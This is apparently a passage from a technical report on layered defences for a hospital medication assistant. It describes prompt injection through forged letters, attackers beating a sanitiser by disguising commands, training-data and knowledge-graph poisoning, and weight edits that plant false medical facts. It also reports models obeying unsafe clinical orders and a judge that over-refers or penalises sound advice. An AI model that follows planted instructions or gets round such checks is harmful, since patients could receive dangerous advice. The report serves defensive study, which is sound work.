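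Labels and ranking do not help against a forged letter that makes a false medical claim without giving an order, because the assistant is supposed to use letters as evidence about the patient. A model that ignored outside letters would be safe from the forgery but would also miss real changes of treatment.

### Sanitisers that delete or rewrite text

A sanitiser removes the suspicious part of a document and passes on the rest. CommandSans deletes every instruction addressed to an AI system, whether hostile or not. The premise is that letters and web pages shouldn't contain commands for software, so the sanitiser doesn't need to judge the intent behind them.

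To build it, Das and colleagues took 4,000 ordinary text samples with no attacks in them and had GPT-4 mark any passage addressed to an AI. They then trained a small language model to label each token as part of such a passage or not. In use, the software deletes the labelled tokens before the main model reads the document. The small model can classify text but can't follow instructions, which makes it harder to manipulate than an LLM doing the same job. A second version, trained with 5,431 further samples that included attacks, gave these results on AgentDojo:

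| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, sanitised | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | Tasks completed without attack, sanitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 3.5% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 0.8% | 79% | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 0.7% | 89% | 85% |

The team also invited expert attackers to defeat the first version. The attackers had the source code, could see which passages the sanitiser had deleted, and could revise their attempts, so the test was closer to an adaptive attack than a fixed benchmark is. Their success rate was 34.4% without the defence and 2.8% with it. Most of the successful attacks disguised the words of a command so that the sanitiser misread them. One presented the command as a compliance rule from a third party. The team then retrained the sanitiser and reports a rate of 1.7%, but the attackers did not get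 to attack the new version.

The distinction between instructions to software and instructions to people suits clinical text, because discharge letters are full of instructions to people, such as to stop warfarin or repeat a blood test in a week. CommandSans should leave these in place, although none of its benchmarks used clinical records. It would also leave in place a false instruction to the patient's family doctor, because that too is addressed to a person.

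Cruder rules could remove clinical advice that patients need. *VIGIL* (2026) protects agents against hostile descriptions of software tools, and its sanitiser deletes recommendations, warnings and any phrase such as "do not", "never" or "avoid". These rules are meant for tool descriptions, where little is lost. If applied to the hospital's guideline library, they could remove the sentence telling patients on methotrexate to avoid ibuprofen, which the assistant needs to answer its patient's question.

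Another design gives an LLM both the retrieved text and the user's request. *No More, No Less* (2026) reproduces the prompt for this type of sanitiser, in which the LLM is told to delete any injection that would make the agent do something unrelated to the user's task. This would work well on a letter containing an instruction to email the patient's records to a stranger. It is weaker against a claim that ibuprofen is safe for her, because she asked about exactly that.

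Rewriting the input is the most ambitious approach. In its simplest form, paraphrasing, an LLM restates each retrieved passage in the hope of removing the attack. Pai had earlier found that this cut attack success by between 55% and 84% on invented documents. On the 122 real documents, the attack succeeded in 30 tasks with paraphrasing and 31 without a defence, while the share of legitimate tasks that the model completed fell from 91.8% to 82.8%.

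PARSE, Pai's own system, tries to rewrite without losing facts:

1. One model identifies the document's field, such as medicine or law, while another call to the same model scores how much the document recommends or directs.
2. Documents with a low score get a simple paraphrase. The rest go through the remaining steps.
3. The model scores each sentence for signs of injection and lists the facts in the document. Stock phrases of the field, such as "treatment resulted in", limit a sentence's score.
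4. A stronger model rewrites the high-scoring sentences heavily, edits the middling ones lightly and keeps the others. It must preserve every listed fact.
5. A final check looks for each fact in the new text and orders one more attempt if any is missing.

With PARSE, the attack succeeded in 19 of the 122 tasks, the lowest rate in the comparison, and the model completed 86.9% of the legitimate tasks. However, the improvement wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the attack succeeded in only four more tasks with spotlighting, which adds almost no overhead. Llama Guard 4 was the only defence whose effect was significant after correction. With it, the attack succeeded in 23 tasks, but the model completed just 64.8% of the legitimate ones.

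PARSE also sends 59% of documents to the simple paraphrase, which showed no benefit in the same experiment, a weakness Pai acknowledges. The list of facts brings back an old problem, because the system will preserve an attacker's false dose if it looks like a fact.

### Detectors that read the model's internal activity

As an LLM processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Some activation patterns track what the user is trying to get, even when the wording seems harmless. An activation detector checks for these patterns.

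*NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) uses the method to protect private information. Das and Fioretto start from the premise that the same disclosure can be right or wrong depending on who receives it. A physician may need a patient's diagnosis, while an insurance agent processing a claim may be entitled only to the policy details. A filter that searches for sensitive words can't tell these cases apart.

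To train the detector, they collect prompts that seek improper disclosure and prompts that don't, and record the model's activations at one layer as it finishes reading each prompt. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the set of weights *w* that best separates the two groups. For a new prompt with activations *a*, the detector calculates a score:

*s* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>*d*</sub>*w*<sub>*d*</sub>

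If *s* reaches a chosen threshold, the software flags the prompt. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the check adds only a single sum. A second LLM acting as a guard adds delay and expense to every message.

Scoring each message separately doesn't help against someone who splits a forbidden question into harmless pieces. An insurance agent might ask which clinic a patient attends, then how often, then which blood tests she has, and work out her diagnosis from the answers. To catch this, Das and Fioretto track how far the model's activations drift towards a violation over the whole conversation, a measure they call activation velocity.

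They also found that the pattern for a privacy violation differs between contexts. A hospital would probably need to train separate detectors for its pharmacy assistant and its billing assistant, and to retrain them whenever it changed the underlying model. It would also usually have to run an open model. Their detector screens for attempts to extract private information, so it doesn't protect against dangerous medical advice.

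### Reminders in the prompt

The simplest defence is to have the software add a sentence or two of caution to every prompt. Researchers at Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system, tested this in two studies published in *Communications Medicine*.

The first study, from August 2025, gave six models 300 cases that each contained an invented medical detail. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the chatbots routinely accepted the detail and explained conditions or treatments that don't exist. A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate cut these errors by nearly half. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites error rates of 50% to 82% without the warning, and Medical Economics (2025) gives a maximum of 83%. Halving even the lowest of these rates would leave one answer in four relying on the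 invented detail.

In the second study, *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (September 2026), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues asked 20 models what they would do when told to act unsafely, for example to start a procedure without consent to keep the operating list on time. Each case offered four choices, two harmful and two safe. Some versions added pressure, such as an order from a senior doctor or a promise to take the blame. The researchers ran every version with and without a short reminder to verify the request or escalate it.

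| Cases | Harmful choices without reminder | Harmful choices with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 501 invented cases | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| 100 cases from real discharge plans | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All cases | 16.6% | 10.1% |

*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. The overall rates depend on the mix of cases, since real discharge plans made up a sixth of the cases but produced nearly half of the harmful choices made without a reminder. The results for real discharge plans are probably more relevant to a hospital, and on those the models still chose a harmful option about a quarter of the time.

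The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Omar's *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, shows that the reminders changed which safe choices the models made. In invented cases with an order from a senior doctor, harmful choices fell from 11.5% to 7.5%, while choices to escalate rose from 27.5% to 41.1%. Most of that increase came from models that would otherwise have declined or done the safe thing themselves. In a real service, each escalation takes up a clinician's time.

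The study's design may also overstate the reminder's benefit. The reminder stresses verification, documentation and escalation, and many of the safe answer options use the same words, so it partly points to the right answer. A model writing free text wouldn't have these options to choose from. Every case also contained an unsafe request, so the study can't show how often a reminder would make a model refuse a legitimate one.

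Nordqvist also reports that the model gave the same category of answer every time in 80.4% of groups of ten identical runs, while some of the other groups included both safe and harmful choices. One good answer in a demonstration is therefore weak evidence. Neither study tested an adaptive attacker, who could write a forged letter to get around the reminder, for instance by claiming that someone has already done the verification.

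### Defences for medical images

Three methods protect image models against adversarial perturbations.

Adversarial training prepares the model for altered images. For each training scan *x* with correct diagnosis *y*, the software searches for the small change *δ* that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to give the correct diagnosis anyway. In symbols, it looks for model settings *θ* that achieve

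min<sub>*θ*</sub> average of [ max<sub>‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

where *f*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the model, *L* measures its error and *ε* limits the size of the change. The search makes training much slower, because the software has to attack the model afresh at every step. The protection is also specific to the kind of change in the formula. A model trained against faint noise may still fail on a larger change or a rotated image.

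Input purification cleans a scan before analysis, without changing the diagnostic model. A common version adds random noise to obscure the attacker's pattern, then uses a second model, trained on ordinary scans, to restore a clean image. But a small tumour can also look like a minor irregularity, so strong cleaning may remove it and the second model may fill in healthy-looking tissue. The radiologist should therefore always see the original scan.

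Perturbation detection flags suspicious scans for a person to read. One method runs the diagnostic model twice, on the original scan and on a slightly blurred or compressed copy. An ordinary scan should give nearly the same result both times, but a tuned perturbation often stops working once the scan is altered. An attacker who knows about the check can search for a perturbation that survives it, so tests of a detector should include attacks designed to evade it.

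All three methods need to be tested for accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images. Suppose adversarial training lowers the share of cancers a model finds on ordinary scans from 92% to 88%, and raises the share it finds on attacked scans from 5% to 60%. The adversarially trained model then misses 4 more cancers in every 100 on ordinary scans and finds 55 more in every 100 on attacked ones. If *q* is the share of cancer scans that have been attacked, this model finds more cancers overall only when 55*q* is greater than 4(1 − *q*), which means *q* above about 7%. Few hospitals are likely to face attacks on that scale. With figures like these, it would make more sense to use the ordinary model for scans from the hospital's own machines and the adversarially trained one for images from outside.

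## How do output guardrails work?

An output guardrail checks the medication assistant's answer after the model writes it and before the patient reads it. The cause of a mistake matters less at this stage, because a rule against daily methotrexate, for example, works equally well whether the model misread the record or followed a planted instruction. But an attacker who can change the material the guardrail checks answers against may get a dangerous answer through.

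| Kind of check | Information it needs | Who could write to that information |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed clinical rule | A set of drug rules and the patient's allergies, conditions and medicines | The pharmacy or its supplier (rules); staff and connected software (record) |
| Claim check | A source document or a database of medical facts | Anyone who can send the hospital a letter, or publish text that the database's builders use |
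| Judge model | The answer, usually the question, and sometimes the record | Anyone who wrote part of what the judge reads, and the judge's developer |
| Uncertainty or disagreement | The model's probabilities, or several answers to the same question | Nobody directly, but whoever supplies the input can influence them |

### Fixed clinical rules

A fixed rule compares the answer with a limit that a pharmacist could write down. Because the answer is free text, the software first has to extract the drug, dose and frequency, and convert brand names to a standard drug code. It also fetches the relevant parts of the patient's record. If the answer recommends 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day, the software compares the daily total of 1,200 mg with the maximum dose. It then checks the record for an allergy to ibuprofen, a condition that rules the drug out (a contraindication), and medicines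 that interact with it, such as methotrexate. If the answer breaks any rule, the software holds it back.

Rules of this kind always give the same result for the same text, and staff can check them against a reference book. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, suggests that narrow tasks such as spotting labelling errors may be more practical in the near term than leaving a model to reason about drug safety by itself. The weak point is the extraction step, because the software can't apply the rules to a misspelt drug name it doesn't recognise.

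A forged letter can't change the rules, which the pharmacy or its supplier maintains. It could still change the patient's record if the hospital's software automatically copies details from outside letters into the allergy list. A sensible precaution is to let an unconfirmed entry add a warning but never remove one.

The drug-name check that Hakim and colleagues built for side-effect reports is a fixed rule. It searches the Japanese report and the English narrative for drug names from a list in GSK's safety database and for side-effect terms from MedDRA, a standard medical vocabulary. The drug list links brand names to generic names, so either can appear without causing a mismatch.

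The check caught every invented drug name in its small test, but it missed misspellings when the narrative also spelled that drug correctly elsewhere, because the correct spelling was enough for a match. It doesn't check doses, and experts found a wrong dose in 34 of the 210 narratives they reviewed. It also worked less well for side-effect terms. Many of these terms had no match even in human translations, perhaps because they contain more ordinary words. Blocking every report with such a mismatch would hold up many sound ones.

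Hakim and colleagues also argue for removing invented drug names before a person reviews the text. A reviewer who corrects such an error might still later remember it as true. The same could happen to a nurse reading the medication assistant's drafts.

A looser kind of rule checks only that a drug exists. In Gangavarapu's proposed design, software extracts drug names and medical terms from the answer and looks them up in a medical knowledge base. If it finds an invalid term, it prompts the model to correct the term and then checks the new answer. This should catch an invented drug, but it can't catch a real drug that is wrong for the patient.

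### Checks against a source or a knowledge graph

A claim check splits the answer into separate statements and looks for evidence for each one, for example in the patient's record or a guideline passage. It then labels each statement as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

*Confident but unsupported* warns that a model answering without retrieved documents can treat missing evidence as reassurance. If the guideline library contains nothing about taking a new drug with ibuprofen, the check should report "not mentioned" as a lack of information, not as evidence that the combination is safe.

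The evidence can also come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of items joined by a relationship. One entry might link "ibuprofen" to "methotrexate" with "interacts with". The checker turns each statement in the answer into the same form and looks for it in the graph. It flags any it can't find, which may include true statements about drugs too new to be in the graph.

Daniel Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, tested a checker of this kind in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US government's patient-safety agency, describes a simulated attack in which the team planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. The dataset was the Pile, a large collection of text for training LLMs,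 and the false material was AI-generated.

According to NYU Langone, corrupting as little as 0.001% of a model's training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, and standard medical benchmarks didn't detect the poisoned models. The team also showed how an attacker could hide a fake article in a web page's code, where visitors wouldn't see it but a program gathering training data might still collect it. The team's example was a made-up study claiming that surgeons can safely open the skull without anaesthesia.

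This figure does not necessarily conflict with the fine-tuning experiments by Yang, Jin and colleagues, where the effect on some tasks kept growing until about 75% of the examples were poisoned, because the two percentages measure different things. Alber's team counted false text as a share of a huge general collection but aimed it at chosen medical topics, so it could make up a much larger share of the model's training text on those topics. The fine-tuning percentages are shares of a small set of examples, all for the same task.

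The knowledge-graph checker flagged 91.9% of the malicious content from the poisoned models (its sensitivity). At that rate, about 81 of every 1,000 harmful items would still get through. The checker doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer, and it runs in near-real time on consumer-grade hardware, so a hospital could use it with a rented commercial model.

Sensitivity doesn't count false alarms, so a hospital would need to measure those on its own traffic before it lets the checker block answers.

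This system has the most direct test against a deliberate attack of those described here, but the attack targeted the model and did not alter the graph. Medical knowledge graphs often draw on published papers, and Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, investigated whether someone could use an LLM to corrupt these graphs with malicious text. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) discuss how false information added to an outside source can lead to harmful answers from systems that retrieve facts from knowledge graphs. A checker that relies on a corrupted graph could approve the attacker's claim and flag the correct one. A hospital can reduce this risk by using a fixed version of the graph and reviewing each update before installing it.

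### A second model as judge

A judge model reads the answer and scores it against written instructions, for example on how likely it is to harm the patient. It can assess problems that are hard to define with a fixed rule, such as whether an answer plays down chest pain. But it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it checks. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a clinical review, notes that GPT-4 missed several clinically significant drug interactions in simulated cases. The review recommends sending alerts to a clinician and never letting software change a patient's medicines automatically.

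CareGuardAI is a detailed example of this approach. Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, describe a system for answering patients' questions that uses three language models in five steps:

1. A small model, Phi-3.5-mini, acts as the controller. It sorts the question into one of six risk categories and looks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy. If important details are missing, it can ask the patient multiple-choice questions.
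2. The controller turns the result into safety instructions, such as "do not prescribe", and GPT-4o-mini writes an answer that follows them.
3. Two evaluators, both running on Llama-3.1-8B, score the answer from 1 to 5. One scores clinical risk on a scale adapted from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risk in medical devices. The other scores hallucination risk, looking separately for false facts and faulty reasoning and keeping the worse score.
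4. The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise, it sends the evaluators' criticisms back to GPT-4o-mini for another attempt, up to three times.
5. If the answer still fails, the system blocks it and advises the patient to see a healthcare professional.

The whole process averages about 13.8 seconds per question. The table shows the share of answers that met both thresholds in the team's tests.

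| Test set | Questions | GPT-4o-mini alone | CareGuardAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientSafeBench (risky patient questions) | 466 | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| MedSafetyBench (harmful medical requests) | 450 | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| MedHallu (questions paired with true and false answers) | 200 | 60% | 99.5% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because CareGuardAI's own evaluators determined which answers passed. On MedHallu, where each answer is known to be true or false, the hallucination evaluator had an AUROC of 0.77. This means it would rate a randomly chosen false answer as riskier than a randomly chosen true one about 77% of the time (counting ties as half). That is too unreliable to establish that almost none of the released answers contain hallucinations.

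The clinical-risk scores also vary little. On PatientSafeBench, the average was 2.02 and all but six answers scored 2 or lower, so nearly every released answer must have scored exactly 2, the highest score the system allows. A slightly stricter evaluator might have blocked most of them.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the controller, which acts before GPT-4o-mini writes anything. In a separate test on PatientSafeBench, the controller's instructions alone cut the share of answers with unsafe advice from 19.7% to 2.8%, and from 57.7% to 11.3% for questions asking for a prescription. In the full system, the evaluators sent back or blocked very few answers, so the tests show little about how well they would handle many bad ones.

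The paper's figures for the system with parts removed conflict, so they don't settle the matter. Without the hallucination evaluator checking answers before release, 42% of answers to MedHallu questions scored 3 or higher for hallucination risk. The full system uses the same controller and writing model, so a similar share of its first drafts should have needed revision, but the paper reports only 0.5%.

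The evaluators can also penalise good advice. In the paper's opening example, a woman six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. GPT-4o-mini tells her to consult her healthcare provider, and adds that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of pre-eclampsia but usually advise against regular or high doses. This advice agrees with the guidelines the paper cites, yet the paper gives it a clinical-risk score of 4. CareGuardAI's replacement answer mostly tells her to ask her obstetrician or midwife. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that their system may refer too many low-risk questions to clinicians.

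CareGuardAI's test questions included many unsafe requests, so they covered some hostile use, but not prompt injection or an adaptive attacker. Its controller and evaluators process only text, and GPT-4o-mini was the only model used to write answers in the tests.

Injection is a particular problem for judges because they are language models too. A judge given the patient's outside letters is also exposed to any instructions planted in them. Giving it only the answer avoids this, but may leave out relevant facts, such as that the patient is pregnant. A reasonable compromise is to give it the answer and a short list of confirmed facts from the record, but not the letters. Some risk remains, because an attacker may be able to make the main model repeat a planted instruction in its answer.

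An attack could also come from the judge's developer or supplier. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* showed that changing 1.1% of a model's weights could plant false medical facts without worsening its performance on other biomedical tasks. The researchers tested 1,025 such facts. As with a poisoned main model, testing the judge on a general medical exam could miss the tampering.

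### Uncertainty and disagreement

The software can also withhold an answer when the model seems unsure, which researchers call abstention. It can then ask the patient for more detail or pass the question to a nurse.

One measure of uncertainty uses the probabilities that an LLM assigns to each possible next token. If these are *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>2</sub> + …)

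If the model gives two drug names a probability of 50% each, the entropy *H* is 1. If it gives one name 99% and the other 1%, *H* is about 0.08. The software can highlight high-entropy words for a reviewer or hold back the whole answer.

When Hakim and colleagues tried this on their side-effect narratives, the ones that experts judged clinically accurate surprisingly tended to have higher entropy than the inaccurate ones. The team suggests that the model may have been overconfident in the cases it was more likely to get wrong. If so, a rule that held back only high-entropy narratives would have stopped a larger share of the accurate ones than of the inaccurate ones.

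The team's other uncertainty check screens incoming documents to keep unsuitable text away from the model. The software represents each document as a list of numbers and measures its distance from the most similar side-effect reports in the training data. A large distance suggests that the document is not a side-effect report. The test compared genuine reports with 25 other texts, including 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles and 7 fake case reports. The AUROC was 0.80, so the check separated the two groups only moderately well. The fake reports were this system's closest test against deception, but they were not written to manipulate the model. All the other tests used ordinary errors.

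Software can also ask the model the same question several times and withhold all the answers if they name different drugs. This can expose a guess, but it offers little protection against a forged letter, because every run includes the same letter and may produce the same wrong answer. Running the question once with the outside letter and once without it would be more useful. If the advice changes, a nurse can see which document caused it. Genuine letters also change the advice, so the nurse would have to review many harmless cases.

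For scans, a common method is to train several image models separately and compare their results. Suppose five models estimate the probability of a tumour in one scan at 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%. The estimates are all low and close together, so the software reports that it found no tumour. For another scan, the models give 2%, 10%, 12%, 85% and 91%. These average 40%, but they differ so widely that the software sends the scan to a radiologist without giving a verdict. A lower cut-off for disagreement catches more errors but gives the radiologist more scans to review.

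Checking whether five models agree works best on unusual or poor-quality scans. An attacker can design an adversarial perturbation that makes a model confident in the wrong diagnosis, and a perturbation that fools one model often fools others with similar training. All five models might then agree that a cancerous liver is healthy. A test that uses only blurred or unusual scans would not reveal this weakness.

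### Crisis safeguards that fail without an attack

A safeguard can also fail on ordinary messages. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. It can show a "Help is available" banner that links to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days of launch.

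The team wrote 60 clinical scenarios and ran each in 16 versions, producing 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had given false reassurance or raised a false alarm about the symptoms. Three physicians had decided how urgently each patient needed care.

ChatGPT Health recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%) to cases that the physicians considered clear emergencies. The 64 responses covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so this isn't a general failure rate for emergencies. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, none of the 128 responses understated the urgency.

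The crisis banner was less predictable. In one scenario, a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results, which did not reduce his risk of suicide.

The team then tested five more scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, bringing the total to seven scenarios, each in two versions, and 224 responses. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions, including one of the six in which the patient had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. Senior author Girish Nadkarni describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

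Nobody was trying to defeat the safeguard. The researchers used the product through its public website, so they couldn't see how OpenAI triggers the banner or why the blood results made a difference. They tested only one version, which ran on GPT-5-mini, and OpenAI may have changed the banner since.

The same problem can appear in a chatbot's output. *Large language models for late-life depression*, which also didn't involve an attacker, found a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 answers from ChatGPT, 8 of 30 from Gemini and 4 of 30 from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

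A hospital can make a crisis safeguard much more sensitive than a filter that blocks answers, because an unneeded crisis-line number takes up a little screen space, whereas a wrongly blocked answer leaves the patient without advice. The medication assistant could therefore show the number whenever a patient mentions self-harm or overdose, whatever else is in the message.

### A contraindicated drug in pregnancy

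Suppose a patient who is 30 weeks pregnant asks the medication assistant what she can take for back pain. An outside letter in her record contains a planted instruction to recommend ibuprofen, and the injection detector has missed it. The assistant politely suggests 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day with food. At this stage of pregnancy, ibuprofen can damage the baby's kidneys and circulation, so she shouldn't take it unless a doctor has advised it.

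| Check | Catches the answer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tone or toxicity filter | No | The wording is polite and contains nothing abusive |
| Drug-existence check | No | Ibuprofen is a real drug |
| Maximum-dose rule | No | 1,200 mg a day is a normal adult dose |
| Drug-name match with the letter | No | The letter also names ibuprofen |
| Contraindication rule | Yes | The record shows that she is 30 weeks pregnant |
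| Claim check against a guideline or knowledge graph | Only if it includes the pregnancy | Ibuprofen does relieve back pain in general |
| Judge given the answer and her confirmed conditions | Probably | It can connect the drug with the pregnancy |
| Several runs of the same question | Probably not | Every run reads the planted instruction |

The assistant's suggestion would be reasonable advice for many adults with back pain. It is dangerous only because the patient is pregnant, which a tone or toxicity filter doesn't take into account. A stricter filter would block the suggestion only if it also blocked ordinary advice about painkillers.

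A judge like CareGuardAI's might stop the answer only because it recommends a drug and a dose. It could then also stop an answer that suitably recommends paracetamol, which doctors generally prefer for pain in pregnancy. A hospital could test whether a judge detects the actual danger by giving it pairs of answers that differ only in the drug.

The contraindication rule is the most dependable check in this case, but it works only if the pregnancy is recorded where the rule can read it. The pregnancy may appear only in a midwife's free-text note or in the patient's message, and the rule may read neither. If the pregnancy field is blank, the software should ask the patient whether she is pregnant before it releases advice about any drug that could harm an unborn baby.

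## How are the layers assembled into one system?

A contraindication rule can miss a pregnancy recorded only in a midwife's note, so a layered design has to specify what each step passes to the next as well as what it stops. It also has to specify what happens when a check is slow, fails or gives an uncertain result.

### The path of a request

The table sets out a reference design for the medication assistant, in the order a request travels.

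| Step | What it does | What it passes on | On timeout or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity and access | Confirms who is asking | A list of the records and tools this session may use | Gives general information only |
| 2. Query check | Screens the message for attacks, harmful requests and signs of crisis | The message and a risk level | Raises the risk level |
| 3. Retrieval | Fetches record entries and guideline passages from controlled sources | Each item with a record of its source | Tells the model and the nurse what is missing |
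| 4. Cleaning and labelling | Removes commands aimed at software and marks outside text as information | The cleaned text and a note of each deletion | Withholds the item and flags the gap |
| 5. Model | Writes an answer or proposes an action | A draft, with the sources for each claim | Offers the patient a nurse |
| 6. Output checks | Apply clinical rules, claim checks and a judge | The draft, the verdicts and the reasons | Hold the draft for a nurse |
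| 7. Action limits | Compare a proposed action with a fixed list | Permitted actions only | Refuse the action |
| 8. Clinician sign-off | A nurse reads the draft, its sources and any warnings | An approved or corrected message | Alerts a second clinician and tells the patient about the delay |
| 9. Logging | Records what happened at every step | A history that staff can search | Suspends actions until the log works again |

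The patient's login in step 1 sets her permissions, and no later message or document can widen them. The hospital's software, not the model, holds the database passwords and fetches the records. A request for another patient's results therefore fails, even if a planted instruction prompted it.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes a similar control for agents outside medicine. Each session has a table of the tools the model may call. The software also signs every call with a short code computed from the call's contents and a secret key, so any change in transit invalidates the code. Signing adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per call. A manipulated model can still send a correctly signed harmful request, so the hospital also needs the table and a check on what each call would do.

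The query check comes before retrieval so that a message about an overdose gets an immediate response. Suzy, a prototype chatbot for people recovering from addiction, has a safety router that evaluates each message first, according to *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)*.

Steps 7 and 8 matter most for systems that can act. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for making LLM systems accountable, notes that an agent may complete an action before anyone can review it. For agents, it therefore replaces output review with advance approval and a budget of permitted actions, and adds the ability to interrupt the agent and undo its work. In medicine, undoing works for some actions, such as adding a draft to a nurse's queue, but not for others, such as giving a tablet that the patient has already swallowed.

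Researchers have paid little attention to weaknesses in an agent's actions, such as misuse of tools. Of the 85 papers on agent security that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, only four (4.7%) dealt with these weaknesses, while about 66% dealt with attacks on what the agent takes in, such as prompt injection.

### The record of where text came from

Each item the assistant retrieves should have a source record that gives its identifier, its author, its date, how it entered the hospital's systems, and the name of anyone who approved it. The software must store this record separately from the text. Otherwise, an attacker who writes a false guideline could also write that the chief pharmacist had approved it.

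The source record has to stay with the text after the model has used it. In step 5, the software links each claim in the draft to the items that support it. The output checks can then treat a claim from an approved guideline differently from one that appears only in an unconfirmed letter. At Galilee Medical Center in Israel, patients can trace each part of a simplified radiology report back to the original, according to Microsoft, whose software the hospital uses. These links help readers find the source, but the source may still be false.

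The record should also include the reasons for each output check's verdict. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a design for mental-health chatbots in which each verdict follows from a named rule and sixteen facts, so staff can recompute it later. A clinician who disagrees with a verdict can check whether the software got a fact wrong or the rule needs changing. The design's clinical accuracy still needs testing against clinicians' labels for those facts.

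A judge model's verdict is harder to reconstruct because the same answer may get a different score after an update. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of such judges, recommends audit logs and version tracking. The medication assistant's log should therefore include the versions of the main model, the judge, the rules and the guideline library used for each answer.

### Blocking, rewriting, warning and escalating

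When a check finds a problem, the system can block the answer, have the model rewrite it, release it with a warning, or escalate it to a clinician. Blocking suits an answer that breaks a firm rule, such as one recommending daily methotrexate for arthritis. The system should replace the blocked answer with advice on what to do next.

Rewriting suits an answer that is too confident but otherwise sound. In Nasarian and colleagues' example from CareGuardAI, a patient who is always thirsty thinks she has diabetes, and the first answer tells her she most likely has type 2. The rewritten answer explains that thirst can have several causes and advises her to see a professional.

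Each rewrite requires another call to the model and another round of checks. The rewrite rate is hard to predict. CareGuardAI rewrote 60.5% of answers when tested without its clinical-risk evaluator, but only 0.5% in the full system.

Rewriting the answer is a poor response to a suspected attack, because a model using the same poisoned passage may repeat the false advice in more cautious words. The software should remove the suspect passage before the model tries again.

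A warning leaves the decision to the patient. This is reasonable for a risk she can judge, such as mild stomach upset, but not for a drug interaction she can't assess. Escalation gives the decision to someone qualified, but it takes staff time. If the assistant receives 1,000 questions a day and escalates 5% of them, a nurse who spends four minutes on each escalated question needs more than three hours a day.

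### Failing open or failing closed

When a check is unavailable, the system can let the request through without it (failing open) or stop the request (failing closed). The default in a commercial product may not suit a hospital. For example, Microsoft's Azure service fails open, completing the request without filtering if the content filter is down or too slow. According to Microsoft, developers can detect this by checking the response for an error message.

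OpenAI's guardrails library also continues by default when a check can't run. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "fail-safe" mode, which is confusing because the safety check is skipped. A stricter "fail-secure" mode raises an error instead. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends failing closed if a review times out.

If an output check times out on 0.5% of 1,000 answers a day and fails open, five unchecked answers reach patients each day. If 1 in 1,000 of the model's answers contains a dangerous mistake, timeouts would let one through about every 200 days. An attacker could do much more harm by making the check time out at will, for example by sending very long messages.

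If the check fails closed, the same five patients a day have to wait for a nurse, which is usually acceptable for advice about medicines. However, an attacker who can overload the check can then shut down the whole service. The hospital can limit the length and number of messages from each user, and keep a simpler check in reserve. If the judge model is unavailable, fixed rules could still check an answer about how to store tablets, while questions about doses go to a nurse.

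When the system fails closed, the software should still show the patient a phone number for urgent advice and, if the message mentions self-harm, a crisis line. It can show both without the language model.

### Checks in series or in parallel

Checks in series run one after another, and their delays add up. Checks in parallel run at the same time, so the patient waits only for the slowest. Three checks that take 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds add 600 milliseconds in series and 300 in parallel.

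Checks can run in parallel only if none needs another's result. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends this for independent checks that spend most of their time waiting for an outside service. It recommends running checks in series if they change the input, because otherwise the result can depend on which check finishes first. In the reference design, the cleaner must therefore finish before the model reads the retrieved text, but the clinical rules and the judge can check the finished draft at the same time.

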